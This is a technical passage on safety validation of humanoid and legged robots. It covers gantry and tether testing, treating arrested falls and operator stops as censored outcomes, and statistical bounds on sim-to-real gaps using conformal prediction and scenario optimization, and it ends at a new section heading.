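The whole robot first moves under the policy's control on the gantry. Claude Opus and colleagues begin with a dry run, with all the software running but joint stiffness and damping set to zero so that the motors produce no torque. A preflight check compares joint positions, speeds and efforts, body tilt and motion-sensor readings with preset limits, and confirms that no other program is sending motor commands. During the live run, a watchdog checks the tilt at every control step and forces a safe pose if the robot leans too far.

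Work on the real robot exposed a fault that the simulators didn't contain. When control passed between the policy and the manufacturer's own controller, both sent conflicting commands to the same motors for about 1.6 seconds, and the operator could hear the effect. A redesigned handover cut the overlap to 0.2 seconds.

Another problem took longer to find. A safety clamp kept each joint command within 0.30 rad of the standing pose, which clipped every wrist command. The log looked normal because it recorded the policy's output before the clamp. A useful log also records the command that reaches the motor. The team widened the clamp to 0.80 rad, so earlier runs can't count as tests of the final policy.

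The team then recorded three motions on the gantry and repeated them in MuJoCo with the same policy and settings. The root-mean-square difference in joint angles was 3.9° for arm gestures, 5.0° for a walk around a closed path and 7.3° for a walk with a turn. In the walk with a turn, the real and simulated robots' headings ended up 166° apart. The simulated floor friction may have been wrong, or the gantry may have kept the real robot straight. The recordings don't show which, because the simulated robot had no gantry.

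At the end of each recording, the software moved the joints to a standing pose for two seconds without using the policy. After the arm gestures, the simulated robot fell during those two seconds and pitched to about −85°. The real robot, hanging from its strap, settled within a few degrees of vertical, so its fall count would have been zero. Claude Opus and colleagues accordingly say that their gantry runs do not validate foot contact, floor friction, unsupported balance, motor saturation or sensor noise.

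### What a line does to the robot

A slack line exerts almost no force. Once it tightens, its tension is roughly

T = kx + cv,

where x is how far the line has stretched, v is how fast it is stretching, k is its stiffness and c is its damping. The stiffness holds the robot up and the damping takes energy out of its fall.

Even light tension in a support line changes the balance problem. When a robot of mass m, with its centre of mass at height h, leans by a small angle θ (in radians), gravity tips it further with a torque of about mghθ. A line with tension T, attached at height a and running up to a trolley that stays directly overhead, resists with a torque of Taθ. If the line runs to a fixed anchor at a distance L above the attachment point, it also pulls sideways as the robot leans, and the resisting torque becomes Taθ(1 + a/L).

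With h = 0.7 m, a = 1.05 m, L = 1.5 m and a tension of 10% of the robot's weight, the trolley line cancels 15% of the tipping torque and the fixed line about a quarter, so the robot looks more stable than it is. But the line also takes load off the feet, which reduces their grip, and a line that lags behind a walking robot can drag it backwards.

Outside support can help a robot keep its balance. In a related experiment in *Humanoid SRL* (2026), a humanoid on a motion platform lost its balance when the platform's movements reached 7.5 cm. With an extra limb braced against a frame, it withstood movements of 10 cm, the experiment's safety limit, and might have withstood more.

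*Robot Trains Robot* (Hu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) replaces the fixed gantry with a robot arm. Four elastic ropes connect the arm to the shoulders of ToddlerBot, a 56 cm, 3.4 kg humanoid, as it walks on a treadmill. A sensor on the arm measures the force in the ropes. The arm gives way horizontally when the robot pulls on it. When the researchers held the arm still horizontally, it often dragged the robot back. The arm also descends by 2 cm over 50,000 time steps, which gradually removes the support.

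They also trained a policy with the arm at its upper height throughout. Its reward rose quickly, then collapsed when they evaluated it with the arm 2 cm lower, because the policy had learned to exploit the support. A frozen policy can't learn to do this during a test, but engineers who tune its gains on a gantry can fit them to the support without noticing.

Rope force is more informative to a tester than a count of falls. In Hu and colleagues' evaluations, the upward force was 0.95 N (about 3% of the robot's weight) for the policy trained with gradually decreasing support, and 3.65 N (about 11%) for a similar policy with no training on hardware. Both could have finished without a fall. Hu and colleagues were training policies, not validating them, and the robot was on the ropes even during evaluation, so their results don't bound how often it would fall without the ropes.

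More slack makes a run more like free running, but it also makes the catch rougher. If a robot's legs give way and it drops straight down, the peak tension in an undamped line with slack s is

W(1 + √(1 + 2ks/W)),

where W is the robot's weight. For a 35 kg robot with 10 cm of slack, a line with a stiffness of 10,000 N/m peaks at 3.6 times the robot's weight and stops it within 22 cm. A softer line of 2,000 N/m peaks at 2.5 times the weight but lets the robot drop 52 cm, which may put its knees on the floor.

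### Arrested falls are censored outcomes

When the safety line catches a robot, nobody learns whether it would have recovered. Statisticians call such a run censored, because it had no failure up to a known time and what would have happened next is unknown. Standard methods for censored data, such as the Kaplan-Meier estimator, assume that the reason observation stopped is unrelated to the risk of failure. That assumption fails here, since the line usually tightens because the robot is falling.

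Suppose a robot completes 60 gantry runs. The line stays slack or nearly slack in 56 of them, and the tension is high in the other 4. The 95% upper bound on the violation probability depends heavily on how the team treats those 4 runs.

| Treatment of the 4 runs | Upper bound |
| --- | --- |
| Count all 4 as clean | 4.9% |
| Drop all 4 | 5.2% |
| Count 1 as a violation | 7.7% |
| Count 2 as violations | 10.1% |
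| Count 3 as violations | 12.4% |
| Count all 4 as violations | 14.6% |

Dropping the 4 runs is almost as lenient as assuming that the robot would have recovered in all of them. Only the 14.6% bound holds regardless of how those runs would have ended. To use a row in between, the team needs evidence about how particular runs would have ended, which is hard to get.

In *Towards Standardized Disturbance Rejection Testing of Legged Robot Locomotion with Linear Impactor*, Weng, Castillo and colleagues (2023) hit the humanoid Digit from the front with a pneumatic ram while it walked in place, loosely attached to an overhead rail. Because the rail stopped the robot from hitting the floor, they judged falls from the operator's observations and the recorded motion. One controller recovered from an impact at 3.214 m/s but fell after one at 3.216 m/s. Another fell at 3.89 m/s but recovered at 4.23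 m/s. A reviewer who argues that the robot would have caught itself because a push was mild could therefore easily be wrong.

A team can avoid this guesswork by including a limit on tether tension in the constraint, for instance by counting a run as a violation if the tension ever exceeds 20% of the robot's weight. The team has to set this threshold before the runs, because afterwards they may be tempted to set it just above the highest tension in a run that looked clean. They should also report the average tension, since a tether could carry 8% of the robot's weight throughout a run without ever reaching the threshold.

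The tether sometimes snags and pulls over a stable robot. Recording tension and tilt on the same clock shows which rose first, but the run still counts unless the test plan excluded snags.

### Operator stops

An operator who presses the stop button because the robot is veering toward a wall censors the run in the same way. If the 60 gantry runs also included 3 such stops, dropping all 7 doubtful runs would give a bound of 5.5%, and counting them as violations would give 20.8%.

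Some stops have causes unrelated to the robot, such as a fire alarm or a visitor walking into the room. The team can leave these stops out and repeat the run if the plan named such reasons in advance. The team should log the time of every stop and the operator's reason before anyone reviews the data.

When violations depend on the operator's judgment, a nervous operator will produce more of them than a relaxed one with the same robot. Using a fixed tilt limit instead makes the results comparable, but choosing the limit is a separate statistical problem.

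Papers don't always report operator interventions, and a trial with no falls may still have needed one. *SafeFlow* (2026), which presents a system that turns text prompts into humanoid motion, reports no falls and no operator interventions in its hardware comparison on a Unitree G1. But each command had only five ten-second trials, so the upper bound on the probability of each event is still 45% per command.

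Weng and colleagues stopped testing a controller after two consecutive falls, to protect the robot. As a result, one controller received 9 impacts and the other two 13 and 14. This rule makes the number of trials depend on the results, so bounds that assume a fixed number of trials no longer apply.

### Slack tether, reduced speed and free running

On a slack tether, the feet carry the robot's full weight and its body can drift and turn. This is the first stage that tests contact, friction and unsupported balance together. The log should include line tension, tilt, foot forces and slips. Tethered tests can't show how the robot behaves beyond the reach of the rail. They also can't show where it lands after a fall, how far it slides or whether its limbs keep moving on the floor.

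In a fenced area without a tether, nothing catches the robot when it falls. Running slowly limits the damage, because halving the speed cuts the robot's kinetic energy to a quarter, and it also shortens the stopping distance. A robot braking at 1 m/s² needs 13 cm to stop from 0.5 m/s and 1.1 m to stop from 1.5 m/s. If the robot is 1.3 m tall, takes 0.2 seconds to start braking and could topple forward as it stops, the faster run needs about 2.7 m of clear floor ahead. The log should record speed, stopping distance and where each fall ends, since the last shows whether the fence is far enough away.

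Slow runs can miss faults that appear only at speed. *Constrained Whole-Body Tracking for Humanoid Robots* (2026) tested safety filters on a fast "karate-chop" motion and concluded that a filter based only on positions can fail because it doesn't account for inertia and tracking errors. The paper also identifies delay as one of the main differences between hardware and simulation. In a 20 ms delay, a hand moving at 0.5 m/s travels 1 cm, and one moving at 3 m/s travels 6 cm.

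A robot may also switch to a different behavior at low speed. Digit's commercial controller makes the robot stand still when the commanded speed is zero, so Weng and colleagues had to send a stream of small speed commands to keep it stepping.

Free running removes these restrictions, but its results apply only to the conditions sampled. Menlo limits its claim for Asimov to flat and mildly uneven ground with mild disturbances, and does not yet claim that a large fleet would behave consistently.

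### Why clean tethered runs don't add to free ones

Pooling gantry runs with free runs can understate the risk of a fall in free running. Suppose a team has 250 clean gantry runs and 49 clean free runs. The total of 299 would be enough for a 1% limit if they were all free runs. But a robot that never falls on the gantry and falls in 3% of free runs would pass this combined test 22% of the time, although the test is supposed to pass unacceptable robots at most 5% of the time. The team can defend an upper bound of 5.9%, calculated from the 49 free runs alone.

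The 1.7% bound on falls comes from 177 humanoid runs that Memmesheimer and Behnke carried out under a gantry, so it applies to a robot with a line attached. The figure for free running may be similar if the line stayed slack throughout, but the count alone can't establish that.

Tethered runs can still inform a prior if they are given less weight, as Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues do with experience from an old setting. The weight is hard to justify, however. A team could compare tethered and free runs directly, but once it has enough free runs for that comparison, it needs the tethered runs less.

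*Sim-to-Lab-to-Real* (Hsu, Ren and colleagues, 2022) uses a theorem to apply evidence from an intermediate stage to the real world. The robot navigates indoor spaces using a camera. Between simulation and deployment, it trains in a stage called Lab, which is more realistic and more safety-critical than the first simulation. In this stage, a backup policy takes over whenever a safety critic estimates that the robot is near danger.

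The guarantee is a PAC-Bayes bound, which applies to a probability distribution over policies instead of a single policy. In a standard form, if the policies succeed in an average share S of N training environments, then with probability at least 1 − δ their expected success rate in a new environment is at least

S − √((KL + ln(2√N/δ)) / 2N).

KL measures how far training on those environments has moved the distribution from the one fixed beforehand. With N = 1,000, KL = 10 and δ = 0.01, the bound subtracts about 10 percentage points, so 90% success in training guarantees about 80%.

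Hsu and colleagues obtained lower bounds of 70–90% on performance and safety in unseen environments, which allow failure in 10–30% of cases, far above a 1% limit. The bounds also assume that new environments come from the same distribution as the training ones, which may not hold in a real building. The team therefore ran the robot three times in each of 10 real indoor spaces and recorded every run as a success, unfinished or a failure. Recording unfinished runs separately is good practice, because a robot that freezes in a doorway has neither succeeded nor hit anything. But repeated runs in the same space are not independent samples of spaces, so the sample size is 10 rather than 30. Even if the robot had not failed in any of the 10, the upper bound on the share of spaces where it fails would be 26%.

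### Expanding the envelope

Flight-test teams face the same problem without the option of a tether. A new aircraft first flies well inside the range of speeds and altitudes its designers expect it to handle, and the team then expands the tested range in steps. One danger is flutter, a vibration that draws energy from the airflow and can destroy a wing within seconds. At each speed, engineers measure damping, which is how quickly vibrations die out, compare it with the prediction and extrapolate to the next speed. If damping is 6% at 200 knots, 5% at 220 and 4% at 240, a linear extrapolation gives 3% at 260. If the minimum allowed damping is 3%, the team might fly at 260 but would not plan a flight at 280 without new analysis.

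A robotics team can do the same with safety margins. It might raise the walking speed or push strength a little at a time, and stop when the forecast margin for the next increase is too small or the last measured margin fell well below its forecast. This catches some problems before the first fall, which a count of violations can't do.

The method works less well for legged robots, because their responses are less smooth. Digit fell after one impact but recovered from a stronger one, which would break any simple trend. This may be partly because the outcome depends on which foot is in the air. Each test step therefore needs several runs, with impacts at different moments in the stride.

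Runs from this build-up don't count toward the final bound either, because the team chose their conditions in order of difficulty rather than randomly sampling the conditions the robot will meet in use.

### Rules for moving up and down

No current standard appears to prescribe a number of tethered trials for legged or humanoid robots. The closest in subject, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, covers machines that need active control to stay upright, but it was still a committee draft in June 2026. According to the original proposal to ISO, one existing standard excludes these robots, another doesn't address the risks of moving around, and a third doesn't cover industrial sites.

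ISO's *Robotics — Performance criteria and related test methods for service robots* (2026) includes tests for legged locomotion, but its scope rules out using them to verify or validate safety requirements. A revision of ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* was at the final draft stage in June 2026. ASTM, another standards body, has proposed a test of whether a legged robot can walk without falling, according to Robotics 24/7's *ASTM International Proposes Test Method for Legged Robots*.

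For now, teams have to choose their own numbers. Here is one possible plan for a humanoid with a 1% violation limit.

| Rung | Move up after | Move down after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Second simulator | Inputs match value by value; at most 0.5% violations in 10,000 runs | Any unexplained mismatch |
| Bench | 8 hours with no missed control deadline under the longest expected delay | Motor response outside the range used in training |
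| Gantry | A clean zero-torque run, then 10 live runs with no watchdog stop | Commands that the log can't explain |
| Slack tether | 29 runs with tension never above 20% of the robot's weight | Any run above that tension |
| Fenced area | 29 clean runs at each of three speeds | A violation, or a margin far below its forecast |
| Free running | 299 clean runs in randomly drawn conditions | Any violation |

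The 29-run gates reject unreliable robots in few runs. A robot that falls in 10% of runs passes such a gate only 5% of the time, so the team avoids most of the pointless 299-run tests. A robot that falls in 0.1% of runs has an 89% chance of passing all four gates and a 66% chance of passing both the gates and the final test. The gates can't raise the final test's false acceptance rate, as long as that test's count starts from zero. Repeated attempts after a failure can raise it, so the plan also has to divide the allowed error among the attempts.

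How far back a robot goes in the test sequence should depend on the type of fault. Claude Opus and colleagues sort failures into four classes: software bugs, errors in the simulated physics, faulty handovers between controllers, and poor tuning. After a bug, the policy goes back to the comparison of inputs in the second simulator. After a physics error, the robot goes back to the bench, and after a faulty handover it needs another zero-torque run on the gantry. They warn that tuning, which is tempting because it is the quickest fix to try, can mask the other three faults without correcting them.

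## Bounding the difference between simulated and real runs

By the time a robot runs freely, its team usually has thousands of simulated runs of the policy and a few dozen hardware runs. Comparing them shows how far to trust the simulator. If the simulator predicts that the trunk will stay 6 cm above the limit, and it almost never overestimates this clearance by more than 4 cm, the real trunk should almost always stay at least 2 cm above the limit.

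The comparison takes four steps:

1. Freeze the policy and draw starting conditions at random from those that the safety claim covers.
2. For each one, run the robot, then run the simulator from the same start with the same policy. Together they make a paired run.
3. Score the pair by its error, which is the simulated safety margin minus the real one. A positive error means that the simulator was too optimistic.
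4. Sort the errors and take a high one, such as the largest, as the gap g. Subtract g from the margin of every later simulated run.

Statisticians call the k-th smallest value in a sample an order statistic. The team has to choose k before it sees the errors.

The error is signed because a robot that does better than predicted poses no danger, and counting those runs would widen the gap unnecessarily. The score should also measure the constraint itself, because a small average error in the joints can accompany a large error in the margin, as in the gantry recordings of arm gestures.

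### From past errors to the next one

Suppose a team has n errors and is about to make one more paired run. If all n + 1 errors are exchangeable and no two are equal, the new one is equally likely to take any place in the sorted list. It therefore lands at or below the k-th smallest of the old errors with probability k / (n + 1). To make this at least 1 − α, the team sets

k = ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉,

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. The k-th smallest error is the conformal quantile, which conformal prediction uses as the gap. The argument doesn't depend on how the simulator works or on the shape of the error distribution.

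With too few runs, k is larger than n, and the gap is infinite because no measured error is large enough. Hsu and Tsukamoto (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in Data-Driven Nonlinear Control*, note that a finite gap needs at least (1 − α)/α runs. That is 19 runs for 95% and 99 runs for 99%. With 19 runs at 95%, the gap is the largest of the 19 errors.

### What 95% means after 19 runs

The paired runs that set the gap are the calibration set, and coverage is the probability that the next error stays within the gap. The 95% is an average over all the calibration sets the team might have collected. A set that happens to include a very large error gives a wide gap with coverage near 100%, while a set with unusually small errors gives a narrow gap with coverage of perhaps 88%. The team has only one calibration set and can't tell whether its coverage is above or below 95%.

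Each error has a 95% chance of lying below the true 95th percentile. In a lucky set, all 19 errors lie below it, so the gap covers less than 95% of runs. This happens with probability 0.95^19, or 38%. Reducing that chance below 5% takes 59 runs, the same number as in the zero-violation rule, because the arithmetic is the same.

If r errors are larger than the chosen gap, the chance that the coverage is below 1 − ε is the sum in the Clopper-Pearson formula with k = r and p = ε.

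| Paired runs | Error used as the gap | Average coverage | Chance that coverage is below 95% | Coverage with 95% confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 19 | Largest | 95% | 38% | 85% |
| 59 | Third largest | 95% | 43% | 90% |
| 59 | Largest | 98.3% | 4.8% | 95% |
| 93 | Second largest | 97.9% | 5.0% | 95% |

Collecting more runs doesn't by itself solve the problem. With 59 runs, the conformal quantile for 95% average coverage is the third-largest error, and the chance that actual coverage falls below 95% is slightly higher than with 19 runs. As the number of runs grows, that chance approaches one half, though the shortfalls get smaller.

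Average coverage would suit a company that calibrates hundreds of robots separately and cares about the total number of failures. A safety claim about one robot includes a separate confidence level, so the version with 59 runs is necessary.

A single fall can make a gap based on the largest error too large to be useful. If the simulator predicted a margin of 5 cm but the robot fell and its trunk ended up 20 cm below the limit, the error is 25 cm, and no simulated run has a positive margin once that is subtracted. A team that expects an occasional fall can plan 93 pairs and use the second-largest error. This also works when a tether cuts one run short, if the team counts that run's error as infinite.

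### The gap as an optimization problem

Control engineers often reach the same bound through scenario optimization, which finds the best solution that satisfies the constraints from n random samples, then bounds the chance that this solution will violate the constraint from the next sample. *Bridging conformal prediction and scenario optimization* (O'Sullivan, Romao and Margellos, 2025) writes the gap as a problem with one variable, g. The solution is the smallest g that is at least as large as every error left after the r largest are discarded.

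If the solution to a problem with d variables is determined by exactly d samples, the average probability that the next sample violates it is (r + d)/(n + 1), where n is the number of runs and r is the number discarded. Setting d = 1 gives the conformal result. The extra variables matter when the gap depends on the robot's speed or position, because fitting each additional coefficient raises this probability as much as discarding another run.

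The exact calculation requires 59 runs for 95% coverage with 95% confidence, but some published shortcuts require far more. O'Sullivan and colleagues give a simple sufficient condition, n ≥ (2/ε)(r + ln(1/δ)), which leads to 120 runs. They also quote a formula that raises the quantile by √(ln(1/δ)/2n), which gives no finite gap until about 640 runs.

O'Sullivan and colleagues also stress that r must be fixed in advance, and they criticize an earlier verification method that set r after seeing all the samples. The follow-up, *Bridging Conformal Prediction and Scenario Optimization* (2026), extends the link between the two methods but does not cover sharp bounds for a given calibration set.

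### When conformal prediction agrees with counting

*On Training-Conditional Conformal Prediction and Binomial Proportion Confidence Intervals* (Coppola and Mazo, 2025) argues that conformal prediction doesn't give valid safety guarantees when it is applied to binary scores (0 for a clean run, 1 for a violation) instead of margins.

Conformal prediction produces a set of scores that should include the next one. If the only scores are 0 for a clean run and 1 for a violation, the set is either {0}, which predicts a clean run, or {0, 1}, which is always right but uninformative. Coppola and Mazo work through a rule based on two calibration runs, which predicts a clean run unless both were violations. In theory, its coverage is at least 1 − E with confidence E². If E = 0.5 and a robot violates its constraint in 60% of runs, the rule predicts a clean run in 64% of calibrations, and its coverage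 is then only 40% instead of 50%. The guarantee still holds, but only because the other 36% of calibrations, more than the required 25%, give the uninformative set {0, 1}.

On this basis they dispute a claim by Vincent and colleagues that conformal prediction reduces to the Clopper-Pearson bound when the scores are 0 or 1. The disagreement appears narrower than it sounds. Suppose the plan allows r violations. If exactly r occur, the conformal limit E equals the Clopper-Pearson bound. If fewer occur, the Clopper-Pearson bound is smaller, while the conformal limit stays at E. If more occur, only Clopper-Pearson gives a bound.

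Exactly the same robots pass under both methods when they are used as pass-or-fail tests with r and E fixed beforehand. The methods differ when used to estimate the violation probability, and Coppola and Mazo are right to prefer the binomial method for that purpose. They are also right that the conformal theorem doesn't apply if a team picks E after seeing the data.

If the team decided in advance that simulator errors above 5 cm are unacceptable, it should count them and use Clopper-Pearson to bound how often they occur. If it derives the threshold from the data, it should use an order statistic instead.

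### From a gap to a safety claim

A real run can contain a violation only if its simulated margin was below g or its error was above g. (A margin of exactly g is still safe.) By the union bound,

P(violation) ≤ P(simulated margin < g) + P(error > g).

Suppose the largest error in 59 pairs of simulated and real runs is 4 cm, and none of 10,000 simulated runs has a margin below 4 cm. Then the probability that a simulated run has a margin below 4 cm is at most 0.05%, with 99% confidence, and the probability that the error exceeds 4 cm is at most 5%, with 95% confidence. Adding these bounds gives a violation probability of at most 5.05%. The confidence in this total is at least 94%, because the probability that at least one of the two bounds is wrong is at most 1% + 5% = 6%.

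More simulation shrinks the first term to almost nothing, but only hardware runs shrink the second. If the robot had no violations in those 59 hardware runs, the zero-violation rule gives a bound of 5% without any simulator. For a 1% limit, subtraction needs at least 299 pairs, and counting needs the same number of hardware runs. Subtraction therefore doesn't save hardware runs when the claim concerns one policy and one constraint, but methods that use paired runs to correct a simulated average can save some.

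Subtraction is still useful for finding weak spots. A condition in which the simulated margin is 3 cm and the gap is 4 cm deserves its own hardware runs, even if the robot has never failed there. A gap that compares whole trajectories can also serve several constraints at once. *Conformance Testing for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* (Qin, Hashemi and colleagues, 2023) bounds the distance between the trajectories of two systems that receive the same input, and shows that a requirement that holds for one then nearly holds for the other. For example, if the real and simulated trunk heights never differ by more than 3 cm, neither do their lowest points. The same comparison also bounds the error in tilt or foot position. This gap is usually wider than one computed for a single constraint, because the trajectories may differ most at a moment when the robot is in no danger.

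Random variation widens the gap further, even with a perfect simulator. Qin and colleagues give an example of two systems whose outputs have the same uniform distribution but often differ widely when paired. If the real and simulated margins varied independently and uniformly between 0 and 10 cm, the simulated margin would exceed the real one by more than 6.8 cm in 5% of pairs. Matching the starting state, floor and battery charge more closely reduces the gap, but some variation always remains.

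Coverage is also an average over conditions. If ramps make up 3% of the operating conditions, a gap with 95% coverage can be too small on every ramp. And if the robot later meets conditions that the pairs didn't sample, the errors are no longer exchangeable. *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues, 2023) widens the bound to allow for this, but assumes a known limit on how much the distribution changes.

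### A gap larger than the margin

In January 2022, *Test and Evaluation of Quadrupedal Walking Gaits through Sim2Real Gap Quantification* applied subtraction to a Unitree A1 quadruped. After a speed command between −0.2 and 0.3 m/s, the robot was allowed to overshoot only slightly in the first half second and had to stay within a set tolerance for the next second. The score was the smallest margin left before the robot broke either limit, and a negative score meant failure.

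The study used Bayesian optimization to choose commands instead of drawing them at random. This method fits a statistical model to the results so far, then tries the command where the outcome could be worst. In simulation, this gave a lower limit of 0.014 on the expected score, so the robot only just met the requirement. On hardware, the study used the method to search for the command with the largest expected difference between robot and simulator.

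| Quantity | Laboratory | Stone ramp |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lowest expected score in simulation | 0.014 | 0.014 |
| Gap | 0.105 | 0.127 |
| Lower bound on the real robot's expected score | −0.091 | −0.113 |

A lower bound below zero means only that the simulator can't be used to establish that the robot succeeds, not that the robot fails. The evidence of failure came from the hardware runs. The worst laboratory run, at full forward speed, scored −0.0454. The study suggests that the battery was losing charge and the motors could no longer reach the commanded speed. Outdoors, the robot failed because it slipped, and the gaps between simulated and real runs on grass and sand were within 0.003 of each other.

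Here the gap was more than seven times the simulated margin, which shows why it should be measured: testing only in the simulator would have passed a robot that failed. But the numerical guarantee is weaker than it looks. It bounds the expected score for each command, so a single run can score lower. The team set the chance of error at one in a million for each search, but that figure relies on a constant they chose, 1.5 for the hardware searches, to limit how irregularly the result can vary with the command. The true value could be much larger if the robot's behavior changes abruptly at some speed.

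Repeating the simulated search 120 times gave answers within 0.009 of one another. This shows that the search is repeatable in simulation, although the spread is more than half the 0.014 margin. The repeats don't test the measurement of the hardware gap.

### Six hundred single steps

In September 2022, Akella and the same two colleagues replaced the search with random samples and an order statistic. They took a very simple model, a unicycle that drives forward and turns, and compared it with both a quadruped and the small wheeled robots of the Robotarium, a shared laboratory at Georgia Tech.

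For each sample, they sent the robot to a random position, gave it a random command, and compared its next position and heading with the model's prediction. They then held the command for a while so that the next sample would be nearly independent. Each prediction covered 0.033 seconds on the Robotarium and 0.1 seconds on the quadruped.

On the Robotarium, the largest of 600 errors was 0.198, which combines position in metres and heading in radians. With 95% confidence, at least 99.5% of single steps have an error no larger than this. The researchers collected 2,400 samples in all, and 0.198 was above the 99.5th percentile of the full set. On the quadruped, they took 100 samples, enough for 97% coverage with 95% confidence, but had no larger sample to check the bound against.

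They then added a random disturbance, no larger than the gap, to every step of the simulated unicycle. They tried at least ten sets of controllers in random layouts of obstacles and goals, with each run lasting up to 200 steps. The controllers they chose had a success probability of at least 99%, with 95% confidence, and tests in 20,000 further layouts supported that figure. On hardware, the Robotarium controller succeeded in all 40 runs, which included three moving obstacles, and the quadruped controller succeeded in all 10 of its runs.

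Akella and colleagues present this as a way to verify a controller with no hardware tests except those that measure the gap between simulation and hardware. The 40 and 10 runs without failure are encouraging, but alone they bound the failure probability only at 7.2% and 26%, respectively. Any stronger claim depends on the argument about the gap, which has several weaknesses.

### One step is not a run

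The 97% applies to a single step, but a quadruped run has up to 200 steps. If errors in different steps were independent, the chance that all 200 errors stayed within the gap would be 0.97^200, or about 0.2%. For the Robotarium, it would be 0.995^200, or about 37%.

Errors in neighboring steps are probably not independent, though, so the coverage rate per step doesn't determine the rate per run. The share of the quadruped's runs that stay within the gap at every step could be anything from zero to 97%. Using the union bound to ensure that 95% of 200-step runs stay within the gap would take 99.975% coverage at each step, and about 12,000 samples.

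An error larger than the gap doesn't necessarily cause a crash, because a robot with good feedback can correct a large error in the next step. This may well be why the hardware runs succeeded, but the guarantee doesn't account for such corrections.

The simulation drew each disturbance uniformly from all those within the gap, so disturbances in opposite directions mostly cancelled out. Real errors can persist in one direction, as when a worn wheel pulls to the same side at every step or a slope pulls the robot downhill throughout the run. Suppose the gap is 1 cm per step along one axis and nothing corrects the drift. After 200 steps, random disturbances leave the robot about 8 cm from its predicted position, while a constant 1 cm error leaves it 2 m away. Feedback reduces both figures, but a controller that passed the test with random disturbances has not been tested against a constant error.

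The samples may also come from situations unlike those in real runs. Akella and colleagues chose positions and commands at random, but a robot avoiding obstacles may spend much of its time turning sharply. If the unicycle model is least accurate during these turns, the coverage during real runs is lower than 97%.

### Scoring the whole run

The simplest fix is to give each run one score, its largest error at any step. The next run then stays within the gap at every step with the stated probability, however its errors depend on one another. If each of the 200 quadruped steps lasts 0.1 seconds, 59 full runs would have added only about 20 minutes of walking, plus resets, to the experiment.

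Hsu and Tsukamoto score runs this way and also deal with the direction of the error. They compare a learned model with the true system and record the largest error in the predicted rate of change of the state during each run. Let q be the conformal quantile of these errors, h(x) the safety margin in state x, and f̂(x, u) the model's prediction under command u. The controller may use only commands for which

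(∂h/∂x) f̂(x, u) ≥ −γ h(x) + ‖∂h/∂x‖ q.

The left side is the predicted rate of change of the margin. The first term on the right lets the margin shrink, but more slowly as it approaches zero, at a rate set by the constant γ. The last term is the most that an error of size q could reduce the margin, whatever its direction, so this term already covers a constant push toward an obstacle. If the error stays within q for the whole run, the margin never becomes negative.

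The probability in this guarantee is averaged over possible calibration sets, so 19 calibration runs would still leave a 38% chance that the true coverage is below 95%. The controller's dependence on q is a more serious problem. The team measures errors under one controller, calculates q, and then builds a new controller that may drive the robot into different states, where the model may be less accurate. Hsu and Tsukamoto assume that the errors are exchangeable even when the commands differ between runs, but they ran all their tests in simulation. On a real robot, this assumption would need checking, most simply by freezing the new controller and collecting fresh runs with it.

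A single gap for the whole run can also be wasteful when the score compares positions, because prediction errors usually grow with time. If the simulator is off by 1 cm after two seconds and 10 cm after twenty, a gap based on the largest error is 10 cm throughout. One alternative is to calculate a separate gap for each step and combine them with the union bound. For 200 steps and 95% average coverage, each step then needs 99.975%, which takes at least 3,999 runs. Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, call this approach overly conservative and use a method by Cleaveland and colleagues instead. It multiplies the error at each step by a weight and takes the largest result:

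score = max(w₁e₁, w₂e₂, …, w_T e_T).

Later steps get smaller weights, so that an error of 10 cm at the end counts about the same as 1 cm near the start. If the conformal quantile of the scores is q, the allowed error at step t is q/w_t, which grows during the run. Each run still gives only one score, so 19 runs are enough for 95% coverage on average, and 59 are enough for 95% coverage with 95% confidence. The runs used to choose the weights must be separate from those used to calculate q, or the weights will overfit the calibration set.

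Ma and colleagues combine conformal bounds with reachability analysis, which calculates every state the system could reach if its errors stayed within those bounds. If none of those states is unsafe, the run is safe however the errors combine within the bounds. This is stricter than drawing random disturbances, and it accounts for errors that persist in one direction. It is also harder to calculate, and their experiments used simulations of tasks such as lane following and drone control.

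### Gaps that depend on the state and command

A simulator may be accurate when a robot drives slowly in a straight line but inaccurate when it turns fast. A single bound on the gap between simulated and real runs has to cover the fast turns, so it is too cautious for slow, straight driving. A simulation-gap function γ(x, u) gives a separate bound for each state x and command u.

Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026), in *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, began with a failure of their earlier method, which assumed that a simulator always gives the same result from the same state and command. They used that method's gap function to design a controller for a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, and ran it 1,000 times from one starting point in Gazebo, a simulator that includes random variation. The robot collided in 44 runs.

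The new method repeats each combination of state and command 1,000 times and compares the average result with the prediction of a simple mathematical model. It then fits a function with six coefficients to the difference in each part of the state, and adds an allowance for sampling error and for states between the sampled ones. A controller designed with the resulting bound had no collisions in 1,000 runs from the same starting point.

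Both sets of runs took place in Gazebo, without a physical robot, so the study measures the gap between a mathematical model and a detailed simulator. It supports a claim about the real TurtleBot only if Gazebo matches the real robot closely, which a hardware test should establish. Sangeerth and colleagues list measuring the gap with real-world data as future work.

The stated guarantee of 95.95% also covers less than the collision count might suggest. It applies to the average trajectory, which can follow a clear path even when individual runs swing to either side and hit obstacles. The proof also applies Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how far a sample average is likely to stray from the true one, to only one state and command at a time. A run passes through hundreds of states, so here too a guarantee for single steps doesn't automatically extend to the whole run.

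The fitted function hardly varied. For the TurtleBot's position along one axis, it was 0.112 plus 0.00081 times the forward speed. The speed was at most 1 m/s, so it changed the gap by less than 1%. The improvement seems to have come from allowing for randomness and from a wider margin, not from making the gap depend on the state.

Repeating this procedure on hardware would be very slow. The TurtleBot had 441 possible commands, so testing each one 1,000 times would take 441,000 trials for a single state. At one second per trial, that is about five days, not counting the time to return the robot to exactly the same state between trials.

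Fitting the function to whole hardware runs is more realistic, but each added coefficient increases the number of runs needed. By the scenario bound, a gap function with six coefficients needs 208 runs for 95% coverage with 95% confidence, compared with 59 for a single number. The team can reduce the number of new runs by taking the shape of the function from simulation or old hardware data and using the new runs only to set its scale. It divides the error at each step by the value that the function predicts, and scores each run by its largest ratio. If the highest score in 59 runs is 1.8, it multiplies the whole function by 1.8. A badly chosen shape makes the gap wider than necessary, but the coverage still holds because the scale comes from the new hardware runs.

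## Setting the alarm threshold of a safety critic from hardware data

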